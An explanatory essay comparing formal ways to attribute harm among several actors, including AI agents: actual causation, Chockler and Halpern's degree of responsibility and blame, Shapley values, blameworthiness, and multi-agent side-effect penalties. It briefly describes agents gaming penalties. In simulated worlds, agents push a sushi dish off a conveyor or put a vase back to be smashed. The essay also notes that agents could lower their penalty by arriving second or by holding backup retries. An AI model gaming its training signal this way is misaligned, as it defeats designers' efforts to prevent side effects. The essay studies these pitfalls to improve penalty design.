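# Degree of responsibility and the Shapley value as ways to attribute harm caused by AI agents

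## Harms with several causes and the two uses of an attribution

Attributing harm means working out how much of a bad outcome is due to each actor who helped cause it. Lawyers and philosophers have long studied this question for people. It now also arises for AI agents (programs and robots that choose their own actions), because they increasingly work alongside people, other agents and other companies' machines. The formal answers come mostly from two fields. The theory of actual causation deals with what caused an outcome in a particular case, and Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern used it to define a score called the degree of responsibility. Cooperative game theory is the mathematics of dividing a joint cost or gain among the members of a group, and its best-known rule is the Shapley value. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) surveys both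 approaches and describes the game-theoretic one as more recent.

People want these numbers both to assign blame after something has gone wrong and to penalise an agent in training so that it learns to do less harm. A measure that suits one purpose may suit the other badly.

### A lawn and two vehicles

Suppose a delivery robot drives across a lawn to shorten its route, and a second vehicle, run by a different company, crosses the same lawn that morning. By noon the lawn is ruined. In version A, the ground is so soft that either crossing alone would have ruined the lawn. In version B, the ground is firmer, and the grass recovers from one crossing but not from two.

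Checking whether the lawn would have survived without the robot, which lawyers call the but-for test, doesn't divide the harm between the robot and the second vehicle. In version B, the lawn would have survived if either had been absent, so each is responsible for the whole harm under the test. In version A, the lawn would have died even if one of them had been absent, so neither gets a share.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) illustrates the same failure with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet most people want to call her throw the cause. Both this case and version A are overdetermined harms, meaning that the harm would have happened even if any one actor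 had refrained. But Billy's rock never touches an intact bottle, whereas both vehicles in version A dig into the grass. That difference determines Billy's share under some measures and has no effect under others.

### Structural causal models

Anything exact about "without the robot" needs a description of what depends on what. The usual one is a structural causal model, which Halpern and Pearl (2013), in *Causes and Explanations*, use to define an actual cause. Such a model has variables, and for each variable it explains there is an equation that gives its value in terms of the others. Three are enough for the lawn. R is 1 if the robot crosses and 0 if it does not, V does the same job for the second vehicle, and L is 1 if the lawn ends up ruined. Whatever led the two vehicles to cross (instructions, traffic, a late start) stays in the background as given. The whole difference between the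 versions sits in one equation:

- Version A: L = max(R, V)
- Version B: L = min(R, V)

Halpern and Pearl give an example of a harm with several causes, in which two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest. The example has two versions, one where a single match is enough to burn the forest down and one where it takes both.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, replacing the equation that would otherwise determine it and leaving every other equation unchanged. Setting R to 0 while V stays at 1 gives L = max(0, 1) = 1 in version A and L = min(0, 1) = 0 in version B, which is the but-for test again. An intervention can also set more than one variable. If V is held at 0 in version A, what happens to the lawn depends entirely on the robot. A supposed change like this one to V is called a contingency. By allowing contingencies, Halpern and Pearl can count each arsonist as an actual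 cause of the fire even when one match would have been enough.

The verdict depends on the model, which someone has to choose. Halpern and Pearl acknowledge this, noting that oxygen can stay in the background for most forest fires, but an analyst of fires on Mount Everest would want to include it as a variable. In the lawn example, soft ground is a background condition, but if it turns out that a contractor left the sprinklers on overnight, the contractor becomes a third actor. The equations matter as much as the list of variables. If the second vehicle was only following the robot, its equation is V = R, and removing the robot removes both. The but-for test then attributes the whole harm to the robot, even in version A.

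### Default actions and the coalition value

An intervention must also specify which action replaces the actor's real one. "Without the robot" could mean that the robot was switched off, waited at the kerb, or took the path. The default action is the harmless action used as the replacement. In this example, the default action for both vehicles is to drive round by the path.

Now write H(S) for the harm that results if the actors in the set S act as they did and all others take their default actions. This is the coalition value of S. Counting a ruined lawn as one unit of harm, the equations give every value directly:

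| Actors who act as they did | H in version A | H in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Robot only | 1 | 0 |
| Second vehicle only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The but-for test compares the last row with the row in which only one actor is missing. For the robot, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0 in version A and 1 − 0 = 1 in version B. The Shapley value and related measures also use the other rows, and differ from one another only in how they weight the steps between rows.

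*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) applies the same construction to a machine-learning model's prediction: some inputs keep their actual values, the rest take baseline values, and the Shapley value divides the resulting difference in the prediction among the inputs. The paper also gives a warning that applies to harm. Writers often justify the Shapley value by a theorem that it is the only rule with certain good properties, but the theorem applies only after someone has fixed the numbers in the table. Different ways of "turning off" an input give very different shares, and all of them are Shapley values.

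In H(S), the actors in S do what they actually did, even if they would have reacted to a change in someone else's behaviour. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give an example in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and had she not done so, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. If Eve is free to react, Bob loses his clubs with or without Alice, so Alice has done no harm. If Eve still does nothing, as actually happened, Alice's theft accounts for the entire loss. Richens and colleagues regard both versions as legitimate questions about harm, and H(S) corresponds to the second, in which Eve's behaviour is fixed.

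The default action often reflects a norm. Richens and colleagues compare a bystander and a doctor who both fail to treat a sick patient, although clinical guidelines require the doctor to do so. They find no harm when they compare the bystander's inaction with a default of no treatment, but some harm when they compare the doctor's with the guideline treatment. The same choice arises in the lawn example if a groundskeeper left the gate open. If the default is to leave it open, the groundskeeper adds nothing to any row of the table. If the default is to lock it, because that was the groundskeeper's job, the open gate becomes a condition of the harm in both versions. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for auditing accidents among robots and AI agents, treats omissions similarly by assigning a separate variable to a halt command that a supervisor had a duty to send but did not.

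Some papers don't use default actions. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of well-being instead, and counts an event as harmful only if the outcome is worse than both that level and what would otherwise have happened. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that everyone outside the coalition does whatever makes the harm least likely. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they are certain to crash. A car that brakes still fails to stop with probability 0.2 if it is the first and 0.6 if it is the second. The coalition values are 1 for both cars, 0.6 for the first alone, 0.2 for the second alone, and 0.12 for the empty coalition. Because the 0.12 risk would have remained even if both had braked, the two cars share only the other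 0.88.

Using "brake" as the default action would give the same four numbers. The methods give different numbers when an outsider could actively prevent the harm, beyond just behaving harmlessly. If the second vehicle could have kept the robot out by parking across the lawn's only entrance, the value for "robot only" in version A falls from 1 to 0. The robot's share then depends on a rescue that nobody had reason to expect of the other driver.

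### How a side-effect penalty works

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more of it. If a designer rewards a delivery robot for speed and doesn't account for damage to lawns, the robot will learn to drive across them when that is faster. Designers can't list everything the robot must leave alone, so researchers have looked for a general term, called a side-effect penalty, to subtract from the reward whenever the agent does harm that its task did not require.

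Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as r − β·d, where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline state, and β sets the weight of d. If a robot crossing a room can walk round a vase with only a short delay, a moderate β is enough to protect the vase. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, so β should be low enough that the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. Richens and colleagues propose an objective of the same form, U − λh, where U is the user's utility, h is the harm compared with the default action, and λ is the agent's aversion to causing harm.

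Both formulas are simplest with one agent. With several, a designer must attribute the joint harm by deciding how much of it to put into each agent's penalty. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) study robots that do little or no damage alone but do damage together, as in version B of the lawn. For example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves into a narrow corridor can block it for people. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty and splits it into one penalty per robot, and the robots then recompute their routes.

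### Judging an event and training an agent

Blame after the fact concerns a single event. Du and Chen list the people who want an answer: the operator deciding what to fix, the insurer pricing the loss, the regulator, and the vendor whose component may be at fault. Their verdicts separate four questions that negligence law also separates: whether there was a duty, whether someone breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what the harm cost. A verdict can therefore record that a robot broke a rule but that the breach changed nothing. Du and Chen intend these verdicts to inform human and legal judgment, which may also consider what each party believed or intended and whether the division is fair among the people who will pay.

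A training penalty has no such audience. The training program computes it repeatedly, and the agent changes its behaviour to reduce it in any way it can. Krakovna and colleagues built small simulated worlds to show how this can fail. In one, the penalty compared the world with its starting state, and the agent pushed a sushi dish off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it. In another, the penalty compared the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and the agent earned its reward by lifting a vase off a belt, then put it back to be smashed. Neither penalty was absurd as a description of how the world had changed, but minimising either one led the agent to behave badly.

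Moreover, the other actors may not be receiving a penalty. Suppose the detour round the lawn reduces the robot's reward by 1 point, the penalty for a ruined lawn is 5 points multiplied by the robot's share of the harm, and the second vehicle is an ordinary van that will cross whatever the robot does. Any share above one fifth makes the robot take the detour. This saves the lawn in version B, but in version A the van ruins the lawn anyway and the detour only delays the deliveries. A judge might object to letting the robot off in version A, but a share of zero is the correct instruction to this robot in these circumstances. If the van's controller is also learning from a penalty, the case becomes a game between two learners, and a share of zero looks less sensible. In version B, shares of one half and one lead the robot to do the same thing, but for an insurer they differ by half the cost of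 the lawn.

The default action also plays a different part in training than in assigning blame. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) discuss the difference reward, which is the team's reward minus what it would have been had one agent taken its default action. They note that the default is often hard to choose. But the subtracted term does not depend on what the agent actually does, so changing the default shifts every option's score by the same amount and does not change their ranking. Trainers can therefore be pragmatic about the default. Foerster and colleagues average over the actions the agent might have taken, and *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) describes a method that draws the default at random from the agent's own past actions. No court could adopt such a random draw as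 its standard of proper conduct, because in assigning blame the default can determine whether the agent is at fault at all.

Baier and colleagues distinguish backward-looking responsibility, for an outcome that has occurred, from forward-looking responsibility, for an actor's general power over outcomes. The split between judging and training does not quite match this distinction, because a training penalty is usually based on what the agent just did, though it is meant to change what the agent does next.

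### Where the measures part

An attribution is efficient if its shares add up to the total harm. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) distinguishes this property from the weaker requirement that the shares never exceed the total. The but-for shares are not efficient in either version of the lawn example, since they total 0 in A and 2 in B. Du and Chen reject efficiency as a requirement. Their degrees "need not sum to one", because each describes one party's responsibility for the outcome, not a share of it. Dividing a repair bill requires shares that add up to the bill. Whether a penalty requires efficient shares is less clear, since no fixed sum has to be paid.

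The measures disagree most clearly when harm is overdetermined. In Version A, the robot's attribution can be zero or one half, depending on the rule. The van example shows that the right figure for training may depend on whether anyone else will change their behavior.

Triantafyllou and colleagues call an attribution method performance monotonic if an actor's share never rises when that actor switches to less harmful behaviour and the others' behaviour stays fixed. They say their aim is to evaluate what agents contributed, not to help them learn, but they still want this property because agents who know the rule will respond to it. Without it, an agent could reduce its own penalty by doing more damage.

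The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation required. The table for two vehicles has four rows, but each additional actor doubles the number of rows, so ten actors need 1,024 and thirty need more than a billion. The difference reward needs only one extra simulation per agent, though Foerster and colleagues consider even that a burden. Deciding whether something is an actual cause is also computationally hard in general, and Du and Chen can search exhaustively only because they analyse one incident at a time. Training would require repeating the calculation for every penalised step.

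## Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

The but-for test fails on overdetermined harm because it allows only a yes or a no. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) add degrees of responsibility between the two. They start with a committee of eleven people choosing between two candidates. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six votes passes the but-for test. If the winner gets all eleven, none does, since any one voter could have switched without changing the result. Because it would be odd to say that nobody was responsible for a unanimous victory, Chockler and Halpern hold that each of the eleven is responsible, but less so than a winning voter in the close race. They measure how responsible a voter is by counting the other votes that would have to change before that voter's own vote decided the result.

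### The definition of an actual cause

The count rests on Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause, which Chockler and Halpern use in its original form of 2001. Take a candidate cause X = x (the robot crossed) and an outcome (a ruined lawn). X = x is an actual cause if it meets three conditions:

- AC1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
- AC2. The analyst can divide the model's variables into a group Z, which contains X and the variables through which X acts on the outcome, and a group W, which contains the rest. There is also some other value x′ for X, and some set of values w′ for W, such that:
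  - (a) with X at x′ and W at w′, the outcome does not happen;
  - (b) with X back at x and W still at w′, the outcome does happen, even if the analyst also resets any of the other variables in Z to their actual values.
- AC3. X = x is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would do.

AC3 prevents "Suzy threw the rock and sneezed" from counting as a cause. AC2 is the main condition and has two parts. Part (a) applies the but-for test under a contingency, and part (b) requires that the contingency not produce the result by itself. In version A of the lawn example, the contingency that keeps the second vehicle off the grass satisfies both parts, so the robot's crossing is an actual cause. The second vehicle's crossing is also an actual cause, by the same argument.

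### The revisions of 2005 and 2015

The 2001 definition allows too many contingencies. Halpern gives an example from Hopkins and Pearl in which a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C loads and fires his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots the prisoner. If B had fired and C had not, the prisoner's death would have depended on A's loading, so the 2001 definition counts A's loading as a cause. The 2005 revision requires part (b) to hold even when the analyst makes only some of the changes in the contingency. If the analyst changes only C's action, neither B nor C fires and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so the revised definition does not count A's loading as a cause.

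Even after the revision, the definition gives some odd results. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the two dissenters are not causes of the victory. But they become causes if there is a third candidate, even one who gets no votes. This is because the analyst can now suppose that eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, and a dissenter who also switched to that candidate would then have produced a tie. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, dealt with other counterexamples by adding a theory of what is normal, which lets an analyst discard contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened.

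The 2015 definition is more restrictive, since the analyst may only hold other variables at their actual values while changing X. Part (b) then holds automatically, and the dissenters no longer count as causes. But in version A of the lawn, neither crossing is a cause by itself, because the lawn still dies if one crossing is removed and the other is held fixed. The cause is the pair of crossings, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern sees merit in both treatments. Ordinary speech would call each crossing a cause, but the 2015 definition distinguishes version A from version B, where each crossing is a cause by itself.

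Anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is also a cause under the older two, but the older two also count some causes that the 2015 definition excludes, which can affect who pays. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die, though 80 kilograms would have been enough to kill them. Under the 2015 definition, only A is a cause. Under the older ones, whether B is also a cause depends on how much A *could* have dumped. B is not a cause if A's only options were 0 and 100 kilograms, but it is if A could have dumped 50, because the fish's survival would then have depended on B. Halpern does not think the right answer is clear, and notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributor. The example is awkward for anyone modelling machines with many possible actions, because adding an option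 for one machine to the model can make another machine a cause.

### Counting the changes

An event that is not an actual cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. Otherwise its degree is

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of variables in W that the analyst must move away from their actual values to satisfy AC2.

At 6–5, no other vote has to change for a winning vote to be decisive, so k = 0 and each of the six winning voters has degree 1. At 11–0, five other voters must switch to make the vote 6–5 before a remaining voter's choice is decisive, so k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. At 1001–0, each voter has degree 1/501. People who voted for the loser have degree 0. In the lawn example, each vehicle has degree 1/2 in version A and degree 1 in version B.

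The degrees of the six voters in the close race sum to 6, and those of the eleven in the landslide sum to 11/6, so the measure is not efficient. Each degree describes how close one actor came to deciding the outcome, and several actors can each have decided it.

A degree of 1/3 therefore means, in a committee or a warehouse, that two other things had to be different before the outcome depended on this one. Chockler and Halpern point out that engineers can read the degree as a measure of fault tolerance. A component with degree 1 for a system's success is a single point of failure. If three components each have degree 1/3, the system can lose any two of them and still work.

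### Pre-emption

Suppose that instead of wearing out the grass, the robot drives over a sprinkler head and smashes it. A minute later the second vehicle drives over the pieces, and it would have smashed the sprinkler head if the robot had not. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where either of two causes would have been enough but one happens first. The coalition values are the same as in version A of the lawn and do not include which vehicle arrived first, so a measure computed from H(S) alone must treat the two cases alike.

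Actual causation can use that information if the model includes it. A model of Suzy and Billy that contains only the two throws and the bottle has the same structure as version A, and gives each of them 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's better model adds a variable for whether each rock hits the bottle:

- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

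Both throw, and Suzy's rock hits while Billy's does not. To test Suzy's throw, the analyst holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock does not hit and removes her throw. No rock hits and the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. To test Billy's throw, the analyst supposes that Suzy did not throw. Whether the bottle shatters then depends on Billy, which satisfies part (a) of AC2. But part (b) requires the bottle to shatter even when Billy's rock is reset to its actual value, a miss, and the bottle survives because neither rock hits it. No other contingency satisfies AC2 for Billy, so his degree of responsibility is 0.

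Suzy's degree is less settled. The 2004 definition counts only variables that *change*, so freezing Billy's miss adds nothing to the count and Suzy has degree 1. But this contingency is peculiar, since Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and misses. If the modeller rules it out, the analyst has to suppose that Billy did not throw, which is one change, and Suzy's degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern report both figures. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, count every variable in the contingency, frozen or changed, so freezing Billy's miss would also bring Suzy down to 1/2.

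Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, object to giving Billy 0 because that result depends on his rock missing, which nobody decided. They give the example of two assassins who shoot the same person at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. Baier et al. would hold both assassins responsible, even though physics may determine whose bullet arrives first.

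This seems right for judging how each party behaved, but less so for deciding who broke the sprinkler. The pre-emption verdict has a further drawback as the basis of a training penalty, because the penalty depends on whether the robot reaches the sprinkler before the other vehicle. The robot can therefore learn to avoid the penalty by arriving second instead of steering around the sprinkler.

### Degree of blame

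The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known. An actor choosing what to do often does not know them, and Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame to allow for this. They list the situations that the actor considered possible before acting, each with a probability. A situation here covers both the facts (is the ground soft?) and how the world works (does soft ground tear under wheels?). The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over those situations, weighted by probability:

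degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) × (degree of responsibility in situation s, if the actor acts as it did).

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the others hold blanks, but no marksman knows who has the live rifle. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0. But each thought there was a one-in-ten chance that his was the live rifle, so each has degree of blame 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that he had blanks, he would still have responsibility 1, but his blame would be 0.

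The same calculation works for the lawn. Suppose that, before either vehicle crosses, the robot's software assigns a probability of 0.3 to the ground being soft and 0.5 to the second vehicle also crossing, and treats the two events as independent.

| Situation | Probability | Robot's degree of responsibility if it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Soft ground, second vehicle crosses | 0.15 | 1/2 |
| Soft ground, second vehicle stays off | 0.15 | 1 |
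| Firm ground, second vehicle crosses | 0.35 | 1 |
| Firm ground, second vehicle stays off | 0.35 | 0 |

The robot's degree of blame is 0.075 + 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.575, whatever then happens to the lawn.

The degree of blame depends on whose probabilities go into the table. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. Given what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented, and that a doctor who had read the literature would have taken the patient's blood pressure. Given the beliefs that the doctor should have had, the degree of blame is high. A third option is to use the doctor's beliefs after the death. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated each of the three as relevant. With a robot, someone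 has to choose between the probabilities that its software computed and those that competently designed software would have computed. If the software's own probabilities are used, a robot whose software never considers soft ground gets less blame because it was badly engineered.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the actor's intentions and alternatives. They say that Truman was in part responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally would also require considering what else he could have done and what the consequences would have been. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address this in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) with a separate measure, the degree of blameworthiness.

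### Comparison with human judgement

Psychologists have tested whether people assign responsibility this way. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, describe an earlier experiment of theirs with teams of four players, A, B, C and D. Each player had to click on a moving dot often enough within a time limit. A team won if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. Participants judged how much to blame each player on teams that had lost.

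If C alone succeeded, only D's result has to change before A's failure is decisive, so A's degree is 1/2. If B alone succeeded, three results have to change, because B has to fail and C and D have to succeed, so A's degree is 1/4. Three players failed in each case, so a theory that spreads blame over everyone who failed would predict no difference. Participants blamed A more when C had succeeded, as the degree of responsibility predicts.

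The 2013 experiment tested a second factor, "criticality", alongside "pivotality". Lagnado and colleagues use pivotality for how close a player came to deciding the result, which they measure with Chockler and Halpern's degree. Criticality is how much the team depended on the player before anyone had played. In the simple rule that best fitted people's ratings, a player whose success is indispensable has criticality 1, and players who can stand in for one another share it equally. Forty people recruited online first rated how critical player A was in various team structures, then saw nine sets of four results and rated A's responsibility for each on a sliding scale.

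Pivotality alone correlated with the responsibility ratings at r = 0.77, and criticality alone at 0.67. A weighted sum of the two reached 0.90 and cut the typical error from about 20 points to 11 on the 100-point scale. Criticality made a large difference even when pivotality stayed the same. In two cases where player A had degree 1/2, the average rating was 25 when two teammates could have stood in for A and 66 when A was indispensable.

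Sometimes criticality even reversed the order predicted by the degree. When all four players failed, each had degree 1 if the task needed only one success, because any of them could have won it, and degree 1/4 if it needed four. Participants nevertheless held A *more* responsible in the second case. Lagnado and colleagues compare this with bystanders at an assault. If one person's help would have been enough, the degree gives every bystander full responsibility however large the crowd, yet people feel less responsible in a crowd.

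The correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence for the graded scale specifically, because the plain but-for test correlated at 0.74 with the same ratings, and the two sets of predictions correlated at 0.97 with each other in this experiment. A set of cases with a fixed team structure gives better support. A's average rating was 48 when two other results had to change, 58 when one did, and 82 and 90 in the two cases where none did. The but-for test doesn't explain why people gave A about half the scale in the first two cases. The degree of responsibility predicts the right order, although its values for those two cases are lower than the ratings, at 33 and 50.

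The players in these games all wanted to win and had the same information, so the results provide little evidence about negligence or malice. They are more relevant to assigning blame after the fact than to training, because nobody has to accept how blame is assigned during training.

### Actors who take part in many causes

Chockler and Halpern consider only the easiest way to make an actor decisive. Baier and colleagues object that this misses an important part of an actor's power. Suppose one actor could have prevented the harm with the help of either of two partners, while each partner could have prevented it only with that actor's help. All three have degree 1/2, although the first actor had more power over the outcome because it needed neither partner in particular.

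Baier and colleagues observe that Chockler and Halpern designed their degree of responsibility for comparisons across models, while their own alternative, based on the Shapley value, is meant only for ranking the actors within a single model. An investigator comparing two accidents might therefore want Chockler and Halpern's degree, and an insurer dividing the cost of one accident might want the Shapley-based measure.

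But the psychological evidence favours Baier and colleagues on this point. In the dot-clicking game where C and D were indispensable and A and B could replace each other, all four players had degree 1/3 when everyone failed, yet participants blamed C and D more. There is only one way to make A decisive, which is for C and D to succeed, but there are two ways to make C decisive with the same number of changes, because D can succeed along with either A or B. Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado extended the degree to take account of every way to make a player decisive, as well as how many changes each way needs, and the extended version predicted the extra blame. The extension keeps the spirit of the original, but it gives up the simple reading of 1/(k + 1) as a count of changes.

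### Agents that can lower their own degree

Triantafyllou and colleagues show that an agent can have a lower degree of responsibility because it had a backup plan. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. He poisons it at the first, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. If he had planned to use only the first chance, his degree of responsibility is 1. Now suppose he had also planned to poison the water at the second chance if it was still clean. Removing the first poisoning no longer saves the victim unless the analyst also holds the second action at "do not poison". The contingency now contains one more action, so his degree falls to 1/2, even though he did the same thing in both cases. This problem matters more for AI agents, because an agent can plan around the rule that scores it. Software agents also often retry an action that fails, and by the same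 arithmetic an agent with nine retries in reserve would have degree 1/10.

The example depends on whether frozen variables count toward the degree of responsibility. The assassin did not act at the second chance, so the contingency leaves that action at its actual value. The 2004 rule does not count variables left at their actual values, so his degree is 1 with either plan. The objection therefore applies to the later rule, which Triantafyllou and colleagues use, but not to Chockler and Halpern's original one.

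The original rule has a related weakness when an agent repeats the harm. If the robot crosses the soft lawn ten times and the model has a variable for each crossing, nine others have to change before any one crossing is decisive, so each has degree 1/10. If a designer penalised the robot only for its single most responsible action, the penalty would shrink as the robot did more damage. Adding up the ten degrees avoids this. So does combining the later rule with the 2015 definition, which treats the ten crossings as one joint cause made up entirely of the robot's actions.

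Triantafyllou and colleagues repair the later rule with a family of measures. For each pair of an actual cause and a contingency under which it holds, they divide the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency, leaving out the agent's own actions in the contingency. The agent's degree is a weighted average of these fractions. The assassin's backup plan no longer appears in the denominator, so his degree is 1 whichever plan he had. Because the average covers many causes, the family also addresses Baier and colleagues' criticism. Depending on the weights, an agent's degree can depend on the number of distinct causes it takes part in, the number of better actions it had available, or how much each would have improved the result.

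They also change the definition of a cause. In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead. All three Halpern–Pearl definitions count the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, because if the analyst holds fixed the assassin's choice of wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin would have switched to the water if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine. A guard robot at the east gate is in the same position as the bodyguard if an intruder can see it and enter by the west gate.

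Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore start from the smallest sets of actions that, if changed together, would have prevented the outcome. An action in such a set counts as part of the cause only if the agent would have had the same information when acting in the altered course of events. Otherwise it belongs to the contingency. Under this definition, the only cause is that the assassin poisoned the wine.

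To see how often this matters, they used Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards from their hands for a prize card turned up each round. In their version, two teams of two add their bids together, and all four simulated players follow simple fixed rules. For 250 games that one team failed to win, with four to eight cards per player, they calculated how responsible each member of that team was.

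In one five-card game that ended in a 0–0 draw, they found 19 pairs of causes and contingencies. One agent could have won by changing only its first card, so its degree of responsibility is 1 under the later rule. Its partner could also have won with a different first card, but only if a later card was also fixed, so its degree is 1/2. In several of these pairs the later card was the partner's own, and those pairs score 1 under the repaired measures.

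When each player had six cards, the 2015 definition misplaced at least two of the team's twelve actions in most games, by the new standard. Most games had 13 or more causes, and typically at least four of them were redundant. Correcting the causes shifted the two agents' responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the measure. Triantafyllou and colleagues reported the largest shifts in any game to show how unfair an uncorrected attribution could be, so these figures do not indicate what happens in a typical game. Removing redundant causes changed Chockler and Halpern's degree in only one of the 250 games, but the degree appeared to be the most sensitive of the measures to misplaced actions.

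The repair has two drawbacks. First, someone has to choose the weights, and in the five-card game the larger share of responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the weights reflected more information. Second, under the new definition, causes and contingencies can include only agents' actions, so an analyst can no longer hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock missed. The smallest set of actions that would have to change to save the bottle contains both throws. Suzy and Billy therefore get 1/2 each again, and a measure built on this definition no longer accounts for pre-emption.

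## Blameworthiness, belief and the cost of avoiding harm

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what an actor believed, but not on what it would have cost the actor to do something else. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own. Bob did nothing, and Tom died. Tom's survival depended entirely on Bob's choice, yet people don't usually blame someone in Bob's position. Their degree of blameworthiness therefore combines how much the actor believed it could reduce the chance of harm with the cost of doing so.

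### The formula

Suppose an actor did a, could have done a′ instead, and φ is the bad outcome. The believed difference between the two actions is

δ(a, a′) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)),

using the actor's probabilities from before it acted. Each action also has an expected cost c, which can include time, effort, danger and distress. The degree of blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ(a, a′) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N.

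The actor's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value of this product over all the alternatives. The analyst chooses N, a number larger than the cost of any action. Cost hardly matters if N is very large, but if N is only just above the cost of Bob's sacrifice, his blameworthiness is close to 0.

Because the formula takes the highest product, a burdensome remedy does not excuse an actor that also had an easy one. If the robot's detour was very long but it could have crossed at a dry corner of the lawn, the option of crossing there may determine its blameworthiness.

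The robot from the previous section assigned a probability of 0.3 to soft ground and 0.5 to the second vehicle crossing. If the robot crosses, the lawn dies if the ground is soft, or if it is firm and the second vehicle also crosses. The probability of this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the robot takes the path, the lawn dies only if the ground is soft and the second vehicle crosses, which has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. So δ is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5, whereas the degree of blame for the same beliefs was 0.575. The extra 0.075 comes from the case where both vehicles cross soft ground. This case has probability 0.15, and the robot's degree of responsibility in it is 1/2, even though taking the path would not have saved the lawn.

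Now let crossing cost nothing and set N at 8. The robot crosses the lawn in every row of this table.

| Believed chance of soft ground | Believed chance that the second vehicle crosses | δ | Blameworthiness if the detour costs 2 | Blameworthiness if the detour costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.135 | 0.045 |

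In the second row, the robot expects its own crossing to be the one that kills the grass. In the third, it expects the lawn to die whether or not it crosses. None of these figures depends on what actually happens to the lawn.

The measure also gives a separate degree of blameworthiness for each outcome. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. Pulling it lowers one person's chance of dying to 0.2 but cannot save the other five. Someone who doesn't pull the lever has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling it costs nothing, 0.8 for the sixth.

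### Intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, an actor intended to affect an outcome if another action would have been at least as good for the actor had the outcome been fixed at the value the chosen action would give it. If the lawn were going to die regardless, the robot would still take the short cut to save time, so it did not intend the damage. If its early arrival were guaranteed, it would have no reason to cross the lawn, so it did intend to arrive early.

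An actor can also intend a harm without being blameworthy for it. In one example, Jones poisons Smith, but Black would otherwise have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith. If Jones was certain of this, his degree of blameworthiness is 0 even though he meant to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this result is reasonable, partly because nobody is ever that certain in practice. They leave open how to combine blameworthiness and intention into a judgement of moral responsibility.

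A court would want to know about both. Intention matters less for a side-effect penalty, because the agent neither needed nor wanted most of the harm the penalty targets, such as the damage to the lawn.

### Harm that no single actor expected to prevent

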